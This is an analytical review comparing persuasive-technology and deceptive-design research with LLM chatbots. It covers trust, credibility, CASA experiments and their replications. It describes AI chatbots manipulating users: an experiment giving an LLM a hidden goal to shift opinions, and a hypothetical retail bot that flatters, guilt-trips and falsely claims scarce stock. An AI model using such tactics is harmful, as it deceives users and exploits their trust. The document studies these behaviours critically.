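# Trust and deception in conversational agents compared with earlier persuasive technology

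## Two research traditions and the meaning of trust

A conversational agent is software that a person uses by exchanging text or speech in ordinary language. A chatbot is a conversational agent that works in text, and most chatbots today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. People ask chatbots for facts, advice and company, and usually cannot check much of what the chatbots tell them. Researchers studied how far people trust machines, and how machines mislead them, well before chatbots became common. Since the 1990s, one research community has studied how computers persuade people, and since about 2010 another has studied how websites and apps trick them. Both worked mainly with web pages, buttons and fixed scripts, so it is not obvious which of their findings apply to conversational agents.

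### Persuasive technology

In 1997, some participants at CHI 97, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, met to discuss computers and persuasion. They agreed to call the area "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". A year later, in *Persuasive Computers*, the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg (1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours. He defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something.

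Fogg's definition requires an attempt to persuade. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because nobody intended the effect. Machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only if a person intends its effect. That person may be the designer of a video game meant to teach children good health habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become tidier, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

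Most of the systems Fogg found in the literature served health, mental health or education. One was a CD-ROM on which a cartoon character encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did. Fogg also listed ethically doubtful examples, including a slot machine that used animation and narration to make gambling more compelling, and a software installer that seemed to require registration and then dialled the company to pass on personal information. Fogg wrote that designers should, at a minimum, avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom.

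In 2003 Fogg narrowed the field's scope. GlobalSpec's *Persuasive Technology*, an extract from Fogg's book, defines persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviours without coercion or deception. Students who brought in banner advertisements with false alarms about their computers had therefore found deception, not captology. The definition kept deception out of the field, but it also left the installer and the banner advertisement for others to study. Meanwhile, commercial interest in persuasion was growing. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that by October 2010 Fogg was advising corporations on persuasive design and had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google.

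### Deceptive design

That same year Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, named the neglected cases "dark patterns". In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post of 8 July, Brignull (2010) distinguished between bad design caused by laziness or error and design carefully crafted, with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. The examples were everyday ones, such as budget airlines that added insurance to the customer's basket unasked and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. Brignull was concerned with tricks in the products of respectable companies, not outright scams.

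Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern", and explains why in *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology*, part of a later book. The term usually means a design that misleads or pressures users into acts they would not otherwise choose. Even this term is loose, since some of these designs pressure people without deceiving them. The Deceptive Patterns profile *Dr Harry Brignull* lists the European Union's Digital Services Act and California's privacy legislation among the legal texts that draw on this vocabulary.

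The plainest example is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its Prime membership without their consent and had knowingly made it difficult to leave. The button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". To cancel, customers had to go through a confusing multi-step process named "Iliad" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In September 2025 Amazon agreed to settle the case for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million consumers. A company spokesperson quoted in *Fortune* maintained that Amazon and its executives had always followed the law (Smith, 2025).

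Like Fogg, Brignull first assumed that a designer intends to produce an effect. In the later book, Brignull concedes that some deceptive patterns are instead "profitable accidents." For example, a careless writer leaves the recurring charge in a subscription offer unclear, revenue jumps, and the business comes to depend on the money without understanding where it comes from. Customers still lose as much as they would if the business had planned it.

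### How a chatbot differs

Somebody wrote the words on the Prime button, and an investigator could photograph them. An LLM chatbot, by contrast, generates its words during the conversation, in reply to what the user has just typed, so two customers with the same question may read different answers. The company can set a goal and write general instructions, but nobody writes the particular sentences that persuade a user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which researchers gave an LLM the hidden goal of moving people towards one side of a question. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. In both conditions the researchers had to measure how often the tactics turned up in the conversations,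 because the instructions alone did not determine this.

Fogg's idea of inherited intention still applies to a chatbot's goal, which a person chose, but it applies less well to the individual sentences the chatbot produces. If a chatbot flatters a customer into a purchase, the flattery may come from a tendency the model acquired in training, which no one at the shop asked for. Such flattery is closer to Brignull's profitable accident than to the CD-ROM with the vegetable-loving cartoon character.

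### Trust and reliance

Suppose Ana needs a washing machine and opens the chatbot on a retailer's website. It recommends a $900 model over a $600 one. Ana does not know that the retailer earns more on the $900 model.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Ana is vulnerable because she could lose $300 or end up with a poor machine. Her trust depends on her beliefs about the chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so the chatbot may be well informed about washing machines and useless on plumbing. Benevolence is how much it seems to want to do her good, apart from any profit.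 Integrity is following principles she finds acceptable, such as disclosing when a manufacturer has paid for a recommendation. These qualities can vary independently, so a chatbot might give flawless technical specifications while steering every customer towards the machines with the highest margin.

Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when there is little evidence of goodwill, and benevolence to matter more as the parties get to know each other. However, they restricted their definition of trust to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Software has no goodwill to discover, so it is unclear whether Ana trusts the chatbot, the retailer behind it, or a character she half imagines. One influential answer is that people apply social rules to machines automatically, a thesis known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

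Credibility is narrower than trust. It is how believable a source seems, judged mainly by its apparent expertise and trustworthiness. Ana can find the chatbot credible on spin speeds without risking anything on what it says.

If Ana buys the $900 machine the chatbot recommended, she relies on its advice. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Ana might trust the chatbot and still buy a cheaper machine because she cannot afford the other, or distrust it and follow its advice because her old machine has flooded the kitchen and she has no time to look further. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust by recording only purchases, or predict purchases with any certainty from a questionnaire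 about trust.

People can also trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They described the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated trust changes with the system's reliability, ideally for each function separately. If the retailer's chatbot is nearly always right about dimensions but often wrong about noise, Ana should trust it on whether the machine will fit and check another source on whether it will wake the baby.

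Factory operators have training, written procedures and long experience of the same machine to help them with this, while Ana has a few minutes of fluent, polite text. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people consequently trust chatbots more, and sooner, than they trust industrial automation, and that this trust is less well calibrated. They propose thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose employer sets the targets, a comparison that fits Ana's case well. Their argument is conceptual and offers no new measurements, but experiments can test its claim about calibration.

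Some of the features that might affect Ana's trust are social cues, which people normally encounter in other people. For example, the chatbot may have a first name, thank her, or praise her taste. Researchers call praise or agreement sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The chatbot would be sycophantic if it called Ana's favourite an excellent choice despite a poor repair record. Disclosure works in the other direction, by telling her that she is talking to a machine or that a manufacturer has paid for what she is reading.

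### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The chatbot might correctly tell Ana that the more expensive machine uses less electricity, and that the savings would cover the difference in price within six years. This is rational persuasion, because it gives her evidence that she can weigh and reject.

It might instead respond to her remark about the baby by saying that careful parents do not skimp on their children's clothes. Nothing about either machine has changed, but Ana now feels guilty about the cheaper one. Most people would call this manipulation, although philosophers have had trouble saying why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one popular account holds that manipulation bypasses reason altogether. This is too strict, since Ana can still think. Another account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits subliminal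 tricks but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice. A workable definition for experiments is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, and Akbulut and colleagues use a similar one.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. The chatbot deceives Ana if it tells her that two machines are left when the warehouse holds four hundred. It can also deceive her with a true statement, such as "No customer has ever returned this model" when the model went on sale yesterday. A harder case is what looks like an honest mistake, such as the LLM stating that a two-year guarantee lasts ten years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes a long dispute over such cases. Some philosophers think that people can deceive by mistake, while many others think deception requires intention. The broader definition, which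 doesn't require intention, is more practical for chatbots because Ana's false belief is easy to establish and intention often isn't. Any doubt about intention then needs to be stated separately.

Under Fogg's 2003 definition, the guilt trip might not count as persuasion, and the false stock figure would not. Akbulut and colleagues instead treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. The wider usage, in which persuasion is any attempt, honest or not, to change beliefs or behaviour by communication, fits the evidence better. An experiment that finds changed minds has shown that persuasion worked, but someone has to read the conversations to judge whether the means were honest.

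### What it takes for a finding to carry over

A finding from older technology applies to chat if the same cause has an effect there in the same direction and of roughly the same size. For example, to measure how the false claim that only two machines are left affects purchases on an ordinary product page, researchers would run a controlled experiment. They would randomly assign shoppers to a page with the claim or an otherwise identical page without it, and compare how many buy. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in purchases larger than chance would produce must come from the claim.

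If 30% of shoppers buy without the claim and 38% buy with it, the effect is 8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 27%. Headline writers may use whichever number sounds better. With 500 shoppers in each group, the margin of error means the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 percentage points.

Now a chatbot makes the same claim in conversation, and a second experiment compares it with the same chatbot without the claim. If the effect were near 8 points, the finding would carry over. If it were 25 points, the direction would hold, but something in the dialogue would be strengthening the effect. If there were no effect in a large study, the finding would not carry over. Small studies cannot settle the question, because two experiments with 500 shoppers per group could show effects of 5 and 12 points even if the claim worked equally well on the page and in chat.

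Keeping the cause the same is difficult. Many experiments compare a conversation with a static message, a fixed text that the reader cannot answer. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in all, some people chatted with an LLM for at least five exchanges while a control group turned over information cards. Everyone rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after. This comparison measures the effect of the whole conversation against the cards, but it does not isolate the back-and-forth, because the chat may also contain more words or better arguments. Fogg warned against this kind of study in 1998, calling comparisons between computers and other media a dead end because they show only that program X beat pamphlet Z, not how programs and pamphlets compare in general. Fogg advised comparing one aspect of a technology with another, as experiments that change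 a single feature of a chatbot do.

Many recent studies are also preregistered, which means that the researchers made a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they saw the results. Readers can check the published analysis against this plan. Without it, a team that measured trust in ten ways could report only the measure that happened to show an effect. If a study used imaginary purchases, however, preregistration does not show whether people would act the same way with real ones.

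## Theories of why people trust machines, and what each predicts for chat

Theorists have disagreed since the first chatbot about what people like Ana are trusting when they talk to a machine. Their theories make different predictions about what leads people to trust a conversational agent or stop trusting it.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, it was the first language program designed explicitly to interact with people. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, and the reply came out on the same typewriter.

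Weizenbaum (1966) described a simple procedure in *ELIZA*. The program looked for keywords in the user's sentence and chose the highest-ranked one. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for arranging the pieces into a reply. For example, a template could match "I am X", and a rule could turn it into "How long have you been X?" The reply to "I am very unhappy these days" would sound sympathetic, but the same rule would apply to "I am a teapot". If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

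Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. They supplied the purpose, background knowledge and reasoning themselves and read the next reply in that light, so even a puzzling reply could raise their opinion of the program. Weizenbaum expected this impression to collapse once users had to make too many excuses for the program, or excuses that contradicted each other.

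Weizenbaum expected that a plain explanation of how ELIZA worked would dispel the illusion. However, some users were hard to convince that it was not human, and he thought it dangerous that a program could so easily seem to deserve belief. He was more alarmed by 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In it, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists were proposing automated therapy.

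These are anecdotes, since Weizenbaum had no comparison group and did not measure trust. People may also want privacy at a keyboard without believing that the program understands them. Still, ignorance cannot easily explain the secretary's request.

Weizenbaum's account implies that people will credit a chatbot with understanding whenever its replies fit what they have said, and an LLM's replies fit far more often than ELIZA's did. Weizenbaum also argued that a useful conversational system would have to reveal its failures to understand, which ELIZA concealed, so that users could correct them. For example, if Ana asks whether a machine is "too big", the chatbot can show her what it hasn't understood by asking whether she means its width or its drum, instead of concealing it with a guess.

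### Tools, media and social actors

In 1998 Fogg proposed that computers can persuade as tools, media or social actors, a scheme he called the functional triad. A tool makes an act easier or supplies information for a decision. A medium lets people experience a cause and its effect. A social actor offers praise, disapproval or support, and invokes social rules. Fogg imagined an office recycling bin that could fill each role. As a tool, it could weigh the paper and calculate how many trees the office had saved. As a medium, it could show a picture of a tree that grew as the bin filled. As a social actor, it could thank each person aloud.

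Ana's chatbot works as a tool when it narrows two hundred washing machines down to the six that fit her alcove, as a medium when it takes her through a night with each machine running next to the baby's room, and as a social actor when it congratulates her on her choice. According to Fogg, people seem to respond to a computer as a social actor when it has animate features such as a voice, plays a role such as coach, or follows conventions such as greetings, apologies and turn-taking. The makers of a CD-ROM had to design all of these in, but a chatbot takes turns by its nature, so it already meets one of Fogg's conditions.

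The triad is a classification and does not explain why a social actor persuades or how strongly. In *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's book, Atkinson (2006) recommended changes to the categories. Chat adds another difficulty because one sentence can serve two functions. "Excellent choice, that one uses less electricity" contains both a tool's information and a social actor's praise. To find out which persuades Ana, an experimenter would need four versions of the chatbot: one with only the information, one with only the praise, one with both and one with neither.

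### Four kinds of credibility

Whichever function the chatbot serves, Ana has to decide how far to believe it. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, distinguished four grounds on which people find a computer believable:

- Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as the idea that computers have no axe to grind.
- Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report, for example a consumer magazine that has tested the product.
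- Surface credibility rests on simple inspection, such as the look of a web page or the solid feel of a device.
- Experienced credibility rests on first-hand use over time. Fogg later called it "earned" credibility, the name that appears in GlobalSpec's extract from his book.

Experience can also destroy credibility. Tseng and Fogg described travellers who use an information kiosk and gradually discover that it lists only restaurants that pay its owner.

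Tseng and Fogg found less support than they expected for the common idea that people are in awe of computers. In studies that tested this directly, people considered computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less. The research on errors was mixed. In one study, drivers did not dismiss a navigation system that was wrong as much as 30% of the time, although Tseng and Fogg thought a similar error rate would ruin a cash machine's credibility. Small errors did disproportionate damage to credibility. A computer could regain it by giving good information for a long period, or by repeating an identical error until users learned to allow for it, but many users would have stopped using the computer by then.

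Chatbots change the balance between the four kinds of credibility. A web page needed a good designer to look credible, whereas an LLM writes fluently in every answer, right or wrong. Earned credibility is harder to establish. Ana can measure a machine's depth, but she cannot hear it spin until it is in her flat, and she may not buy another for ten years. Repeating an identical error is unlikely to help an LLM either, because it may get the guarantee wrong today and the noise level wrong tomorrow.

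Tseng and Fogg also distinguished gullibility errors, in which users believe a computer that is not credible, from incredulity errors, in which they reject one that is. People who know little about a subject are more prone to gullibility errors, and they also have the most reason to ask a chatbot about it.

### Automatic social responses

These accounts of credibility assume that Ana judges evidence, though sometimes hastily. CASA starts from the claim that much of her response involves no judgement.

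*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that the brain evolved to respond to social behaviour without first checking its source, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. A computer that uses words or takes turns sets off the same response, and the user then applies a rule learned from people, such as being polite. On this account, people can override the response by reminding themselves that they face a machine, but this takes effort, and they tend not to do it when they are tired or busy. The book retells a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who took her hand-puppet Lamb Chop to a congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it.

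Reeves and Nass denied that people who are polite to computers believe computers have feelings. In the 35 studies they drew on, technology experts responded socially to computers just as students and children did, and participants were unaware of doing so. If users sincerely deny that they treat a chatbot as a person, their denial therefore does not count against the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, and researchers have to test it by watching what users do.

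In 2000 Nass and Moon explained people's social responses to computers by "mindlessness", a concept from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In their account, a few cues trigger a familiar script, and people follow it without attending to the reasons it doesn't fit, such as the fact that the other party is a computer. They argued that neither a belief that computers are human nor a deliberate decision to play along could explain their results.

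Psychologists had disputed the concept of mindlessness well before then. Langer had studied how readily people let a stranger go ahead of them at a copying machine, and concluded that they often complied without thinking about the stranger's reason. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports four further studies with the same method. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason given, which suggests that people were listening to it.

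Another objection is that people who are polite to a computer are being polite to its programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving everyone the same interaction but telling some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people had the programmer in mind anyway, the label should have made no difference, but it did, which favours CASA. In Ana's case, this would mean that she trusts the chatbot itself and may never think about the retailer's profit margin.

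CASA should apply especially strongly to chat, because an LLM can supply nearly every social cue that text can carry. The theory also implies that getting used to chatbots will not weaken the social response much, since users hold no false belief that experience could correct. This second implication is less certain. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that the CASA experiments typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation the user is responding partly to behavior that their own earlier messages shaped. Familiarity might then strengthen the social response.

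### Trust that follows performance

Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers began with what operators can observe. Lee and See grouped the information people base trust on into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' account. The match between purpose and benevolence is the weakest, because the purpose can only be the designers'.

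Trust between people often begins with reliable behaviour and only later rests on faith in the other person's motives. With machines the order can be reversed. Lee and See described operators who read an account of what a controller was for and trusted its purpose before they had much experience of its performance. A chatbot that opens by offering to help Ana find the right machine gives her a one-line statement of its purpose, which may be incomplete.

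Trust and reliance then affect each other. An operator who trusts a system uses it, sees how well it works and adjusts that trust, but one who distrusts it leaves it switched off and learns nothing more about it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on the system entirely and another to reject it.

Studies of operators over time suggest that trust has inertia. A fault has its largest effect immediately and a diminishing effect afterwards. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is trust, P is the level of trust that current performance would justify, and τ is a time constant that is larger when trust responds more slowly. Suppose Ana's trust is 80 out of 100 and the chatbot's recent answers justify only 60. If each conversation closes half of the remaining gap, her trust falls to 70, then 65, then 62.5. A time-series model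 of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation.

Trust also depends on the type of fault. Operators lost more trust over a small fault with unpredictable results than over a large but constant one, because they could learn to work around the constant one. An LLM's errors are often unpredictable, so on this theory they should damage trust whenever users notice them.

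That condition is hard to meet. Factory operators see the product come out wrong, but Ana may never learn that the $600 machine was just as quiet. Lee and See also warned designers not to turn automation into a synthetic conversational partner without careful evaluation, because people might attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations.

### Trust that comes from the form of conversation

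Gulati and Oliver's 2026 argument centres on a similar worry. They hold that conversation itself produces trust, through four features that have little to do with whether the chatbot is right. Fluent and coherent language suggests intelligence. Human-like expressions, such as empathy, draw social responses that bypass critical evaluation. Prompt, confident and consistent replies lead users to expect reliability. Finally, a system that saves effort seems to deserve trust because it "works".

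Gulati and Oliver also argue that users disclose more in text because, without another person's gaze and expression, they feel that nobody is judging them. They suspect that this is one reason why many companies have not given their chatbots faces. Lee and See, however, reported evidence that trust between people builds rapidly face to face but not through text alone. Both could be right if seeing a face makes people more likely to believe a stranger but less likely to confide in one. An experiment could test this by adding a face to an otherwise identical chatbot and measuring trust and disclosure separately.

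Gulati and Oliver also expect that a chatbot could lose trust by disclosing its error rates and limitations, because disclosure removes an illusion of competence. Lee and See would consider that loss an improvement if users had trusted the chatbot too much before. The two accounts differ on what happens to trust when accuracy changes but fluency stays the same. Users are learning from performance if their trust closely follows accuracy, but are responding mostly to the form of the conversation if their trust barely changes.

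### Recognising a tactic

Ana may also see through the sales talk. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model to explain how people cope with attempts to persuade them. Over their lives, people learn from advertisements, salespeople and relatives what persuaders want and how they try to get it. In any new encounter, they combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the persuader.

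An action's meaning changes once people recognise it as a tactic. Ana might first take "only two left" as information about the stock. If she then sees it as an attempt to hurry her, she may discount it, shift her attention from the machine to the seller's motives, or think less of the shop.

However, people who recognize a tactic don't always resist it. Friestad and Wright described people who pursue goals of their own, and Ana may see that a discount is a tactic, consider it fair, and take it. Their firm claim is that recognition changes the response, which is usually expected to weaken when the tactic seems unfair or manipulative.

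Fogg relied on a similar mechanism in 1998, when he argued that education about persuasive computers would help people recognise their tactics. Such education is easier for websites than for chat. A pre-ticked box looks much the same on every site, so a teacher can show one example and expect people to spot the next. A chatbot's remark that careful parents do not skimp on their children's clothes may occur in only one conversation, where it reads like ordinary concern.

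The persuasion knowledge model seems to conflict with CASA, which holds that knowing a computer is a machine does little to stop people from responding to it socially. The two may apply in different circumstances. Reeves and Nass accepted that people can override an automatic response when they have attention to spare, and recognising a tactic also takes attention. A shopper might resist flattery just after reading a warning but fall for it at midnight with a crying baby. If so, studies run only in a quiet laboratory would overestimate how much recognising a tactic protects people.

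### Banal deception

The persuasion knowledge model places the persuader and the target on opposite sides, but the media historian Simone Natale argues in *Deceitful Media* (2021) that users of everyday technology help to deceive themselves. Natale calls this "banal deception". It is mild, ordinary and often useful, and people go along with it because it makes the technology easier to live with.

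*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. People only need to be able to type and hold a conversation to use one, so they soon stop noticing the technology in their daily lives. They fill the gaps in what it offers with their own social expectations, much as ELIZA's users did. They also treat its human-like performance as valid to keep the conversation going, which strengthens the impression that it is human-like. This can happen without a trick on any single screen, so Narwane and colleagues want auditors to follow interactions over time instead of collecting screenshots.

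"Deception" is a loose word for some of this. Ana knows she is typing to a program, and she can thank it without believing anything false. But if she gradually comes to think that it cares about her baby, she holds a false belief.

Natale's account also makes responsibility harder to assign. Narwane and colleagues concede that calling users complicit may seem harsh. They discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became their son's main companion and reinforced his emotional dependence on it. Narwane and colleagues note that children are less able to resist, and they hope that users who recognise their own part can withdraw from it. Their position paper does not test whether users can.

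### An ethical test without an author

Even if users contribute to their own deception, designers may still be responsible for some of it. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, a 1999 paper by Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, proposes that designers judge their motives, methods and intended outcomes as they would judge those of a human persuader. Under its principles, designers must not misinform people and should normally disclose what they are trying to do and how. They are responsible for the outcomes they intend and for any others they could reasonably have predicted. The final test is a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

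The golden rule is easy to apply to Amazon's button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", because the button's author can say whether they would accept the same treatment. A manager at Ana's retailer who instructs the chatbot to favour the $900 machine might honestly consent to a salesperson steering them towards a good machine that earns the shop more. The rule can be applied to that instruction, but not to a guilt trip over the baby's clothes that the chatbot produces on its own.

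The principle about predictable outcomes works better here. If the retailer reads a thousand conversations and finds fifty guilt trips, it can reasonably foresee more. By the same reasoning, a company that has read none has a duty to look. Disclosure also works when no person wrote the chatbot's words. Atkinson coined the word "compusuasion" for changes in attitude or behaviour that designers cause without intending to, and proposed that a program should reveal its designer's intent at the start. The retailer can tell Ana that it earns more on some machines, even though it cannot tell her in advance every sentence the chatbot will produce.

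### Five predictions

Between them, the theories yield five predictions that researchers can test in chat:

1. Social cues raise trust even when users know they face a machine. This follows from CASA. To test it, researchers can tell everyone that they are talking to a program and vary only the cue, such as a name or a compliment. If cues work only on people who think a human is typing, the prediction fails.

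2. The effect of social cues does not fade with familiarity. Reeves and Nass found social responses in experts, but experience with computers in general is not the same as months with one chatbot. A proper test compares the effect of the same cue in the first week and much later, and allows for changes in the chatbot itself.

3. Recognising a tactic weakens it. The persuasion knowledge model leads to this prediction, at least for tactics that people consider unfair. A warning or a lesson should then reduce the tactic's effect. If social responses are as automatic as CASA suggests, the protection should shrink when users are tired or distracted.

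4. Trust adjusts to observed accuracy. Lee and See's theory requires this wherever users can see whether the system was right, and so does the idea of earned credibility. Gulati and Oliver give reasons to expect that fluent conversation will slow the adjustment or leave it incomplete.

5. Heavy-handed tactics cost trust. When people recognise pressure, they may think worse of whoever applies it, as the kiosk's users did when they noticed its bias. Lee and See also noted that some people find photographs and other trust-raising features on websites manipulative. A tactic may still raise sales while it lowers trust.

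## Laboratory experiments on flattery, reciprocity and human-like cues

The prediction that social cues work even on people who know they are dealing with a machine rests largely on experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s. The computers in these experiments had few human features, and some showed only plain text. Other researchers have since tried to repeat some of the experiments with mixed success, and have run new ones with LLM chatbots that agree with people, praise them or sound friendly.

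### The Stanford experiments

Students usually judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks them about it than when a stranger does. In 1994 Nass and two colleagues tested whether people extend this courtesy to computers. A computer showed Stanford undergraduates 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test. It showed every student the same score, eight correct answers, along with messages praising its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent". One group did this on the same computer, a second on an identical computer in another room, and a third on paper.

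The comparison between the first two groups is known as the same-computer/different-computer design. Both groups had the same lesson and answered the same questions on the same kind of machine. They differed only in whether they rated the computer on that computer or on another one. Someone who regards a computer as a tool has no reason to rate it more kindly when answering on the computer being rated.

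Each group had ten people. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the original study's average ratings as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from person to person, which Nass's team took as a sign of white lies. A fuller report, *Are people polite to computers?*, describes two studies with 30 participants each, in which people were polite to a text-based computer and to a voice-based one. The text-based computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and expressed no emotions, so very few cues seemed to be enough to prompt politeness.

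In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) used the same design to test whether people return a computer's favours. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, participants could compare as many colours as they liked to help a computer build a palette that matched human perception. Half of them stayed at the same computer, and half moved to an identical one.

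Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to another made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. After mediocre results, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. A good mood after useful results does not explain the findings, because it would have lasted when people changed computers. The disruption of moving does not explain them either, because it should have made people work worse after both useful and mediocre results.

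This experiment is important because it measured what people did as well as what they said they felt. However, some of the statistics in the short paper are inconsistent. It reports 2 and 74 degrees of freedom for the key interaction, but these numbers depend on the design and the sample size, and an experiment of this kind with 76 people has 1 and 72. The averages may well be right, but the exact significance levels are uncertain.

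*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery on 41 people. Each participant thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. After a wrong guess, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer do better next time. One group received praise for their questions and believed it reflected the questions' quality. A second group received praise but knew it had nothing to do with what they had typed. A third received only generic feedback.

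People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer than people who received generic feedback. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. This supports CASA, since a person who was simply weighing evidence would ignore a compliment they knew to be random. But the study could not show that empty and sincere praise work equally well, because with about 14 people in each group it could have detected only a large difference between them.

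Two further experiments seemed to confirm that simple text was enough to prompt social responses. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues to give computers dominant or submissive "personalities". They found that 48 participants responded to these much as they would to people with similar personalities. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls an experiment published in 2006 in which computers praised or criticised people for their work on easy or hard tasks. Participants consistently responded more positively to the praise.

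### Attempts to repeat them

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script and materials but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The 132 participants had an average age of about 23. The politeness effect had disappeared. Ratings averaged 5.7 both in the group that answered on the same computer and in the group that answered on a different one, and they varied equally in both groups.

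The size of the original effect may explain part of this. It was about 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores typically differ from the average), which is very large for a psychology experiment. With ten people in each group, only a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more could have been statistically significant, so the study could have detected a smaller true effect only by overestimating it. The margin of error in Heyselaar's replication runs from about −0.4 to +0.3 standard deviations, which rules out anything like the original effect in this group of young adults but does not rule out slight politeness.

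Heyselaar prefers another explanation, that computers are no longer novel. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that commented on their performance was unusual. Later studies tended to find social responses to technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005. If this explanation is right, chatbots will also lose their social effects as people get used to them, contrary to the prediction that social cues keep working despite familiarity.

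Novelty does not easily explain every result. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz challenged CASA with a structured text conversation and argued that people behave differently with computers than with other people. To fit such results into the novelty account, Heyselaar has to assume that text-based chatbots were already familiar in 2003, which is debatable.

Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite to both computers. People now often assume that their devices share data through the cloud, so participants may have thought that the first computer could access what they typed on the second. The averages fit this idea, since both are close to the 5.6 that the Stanford students gave when they rated the computer on that same computer, and well above the 4.5 they gave when they rated it elsewhere. But Dutch participants in 2022 may simply have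 used the rating scale differently. A follow-up could distinguish between these explanations by telling some participants that the second computer isn't connected to anything.

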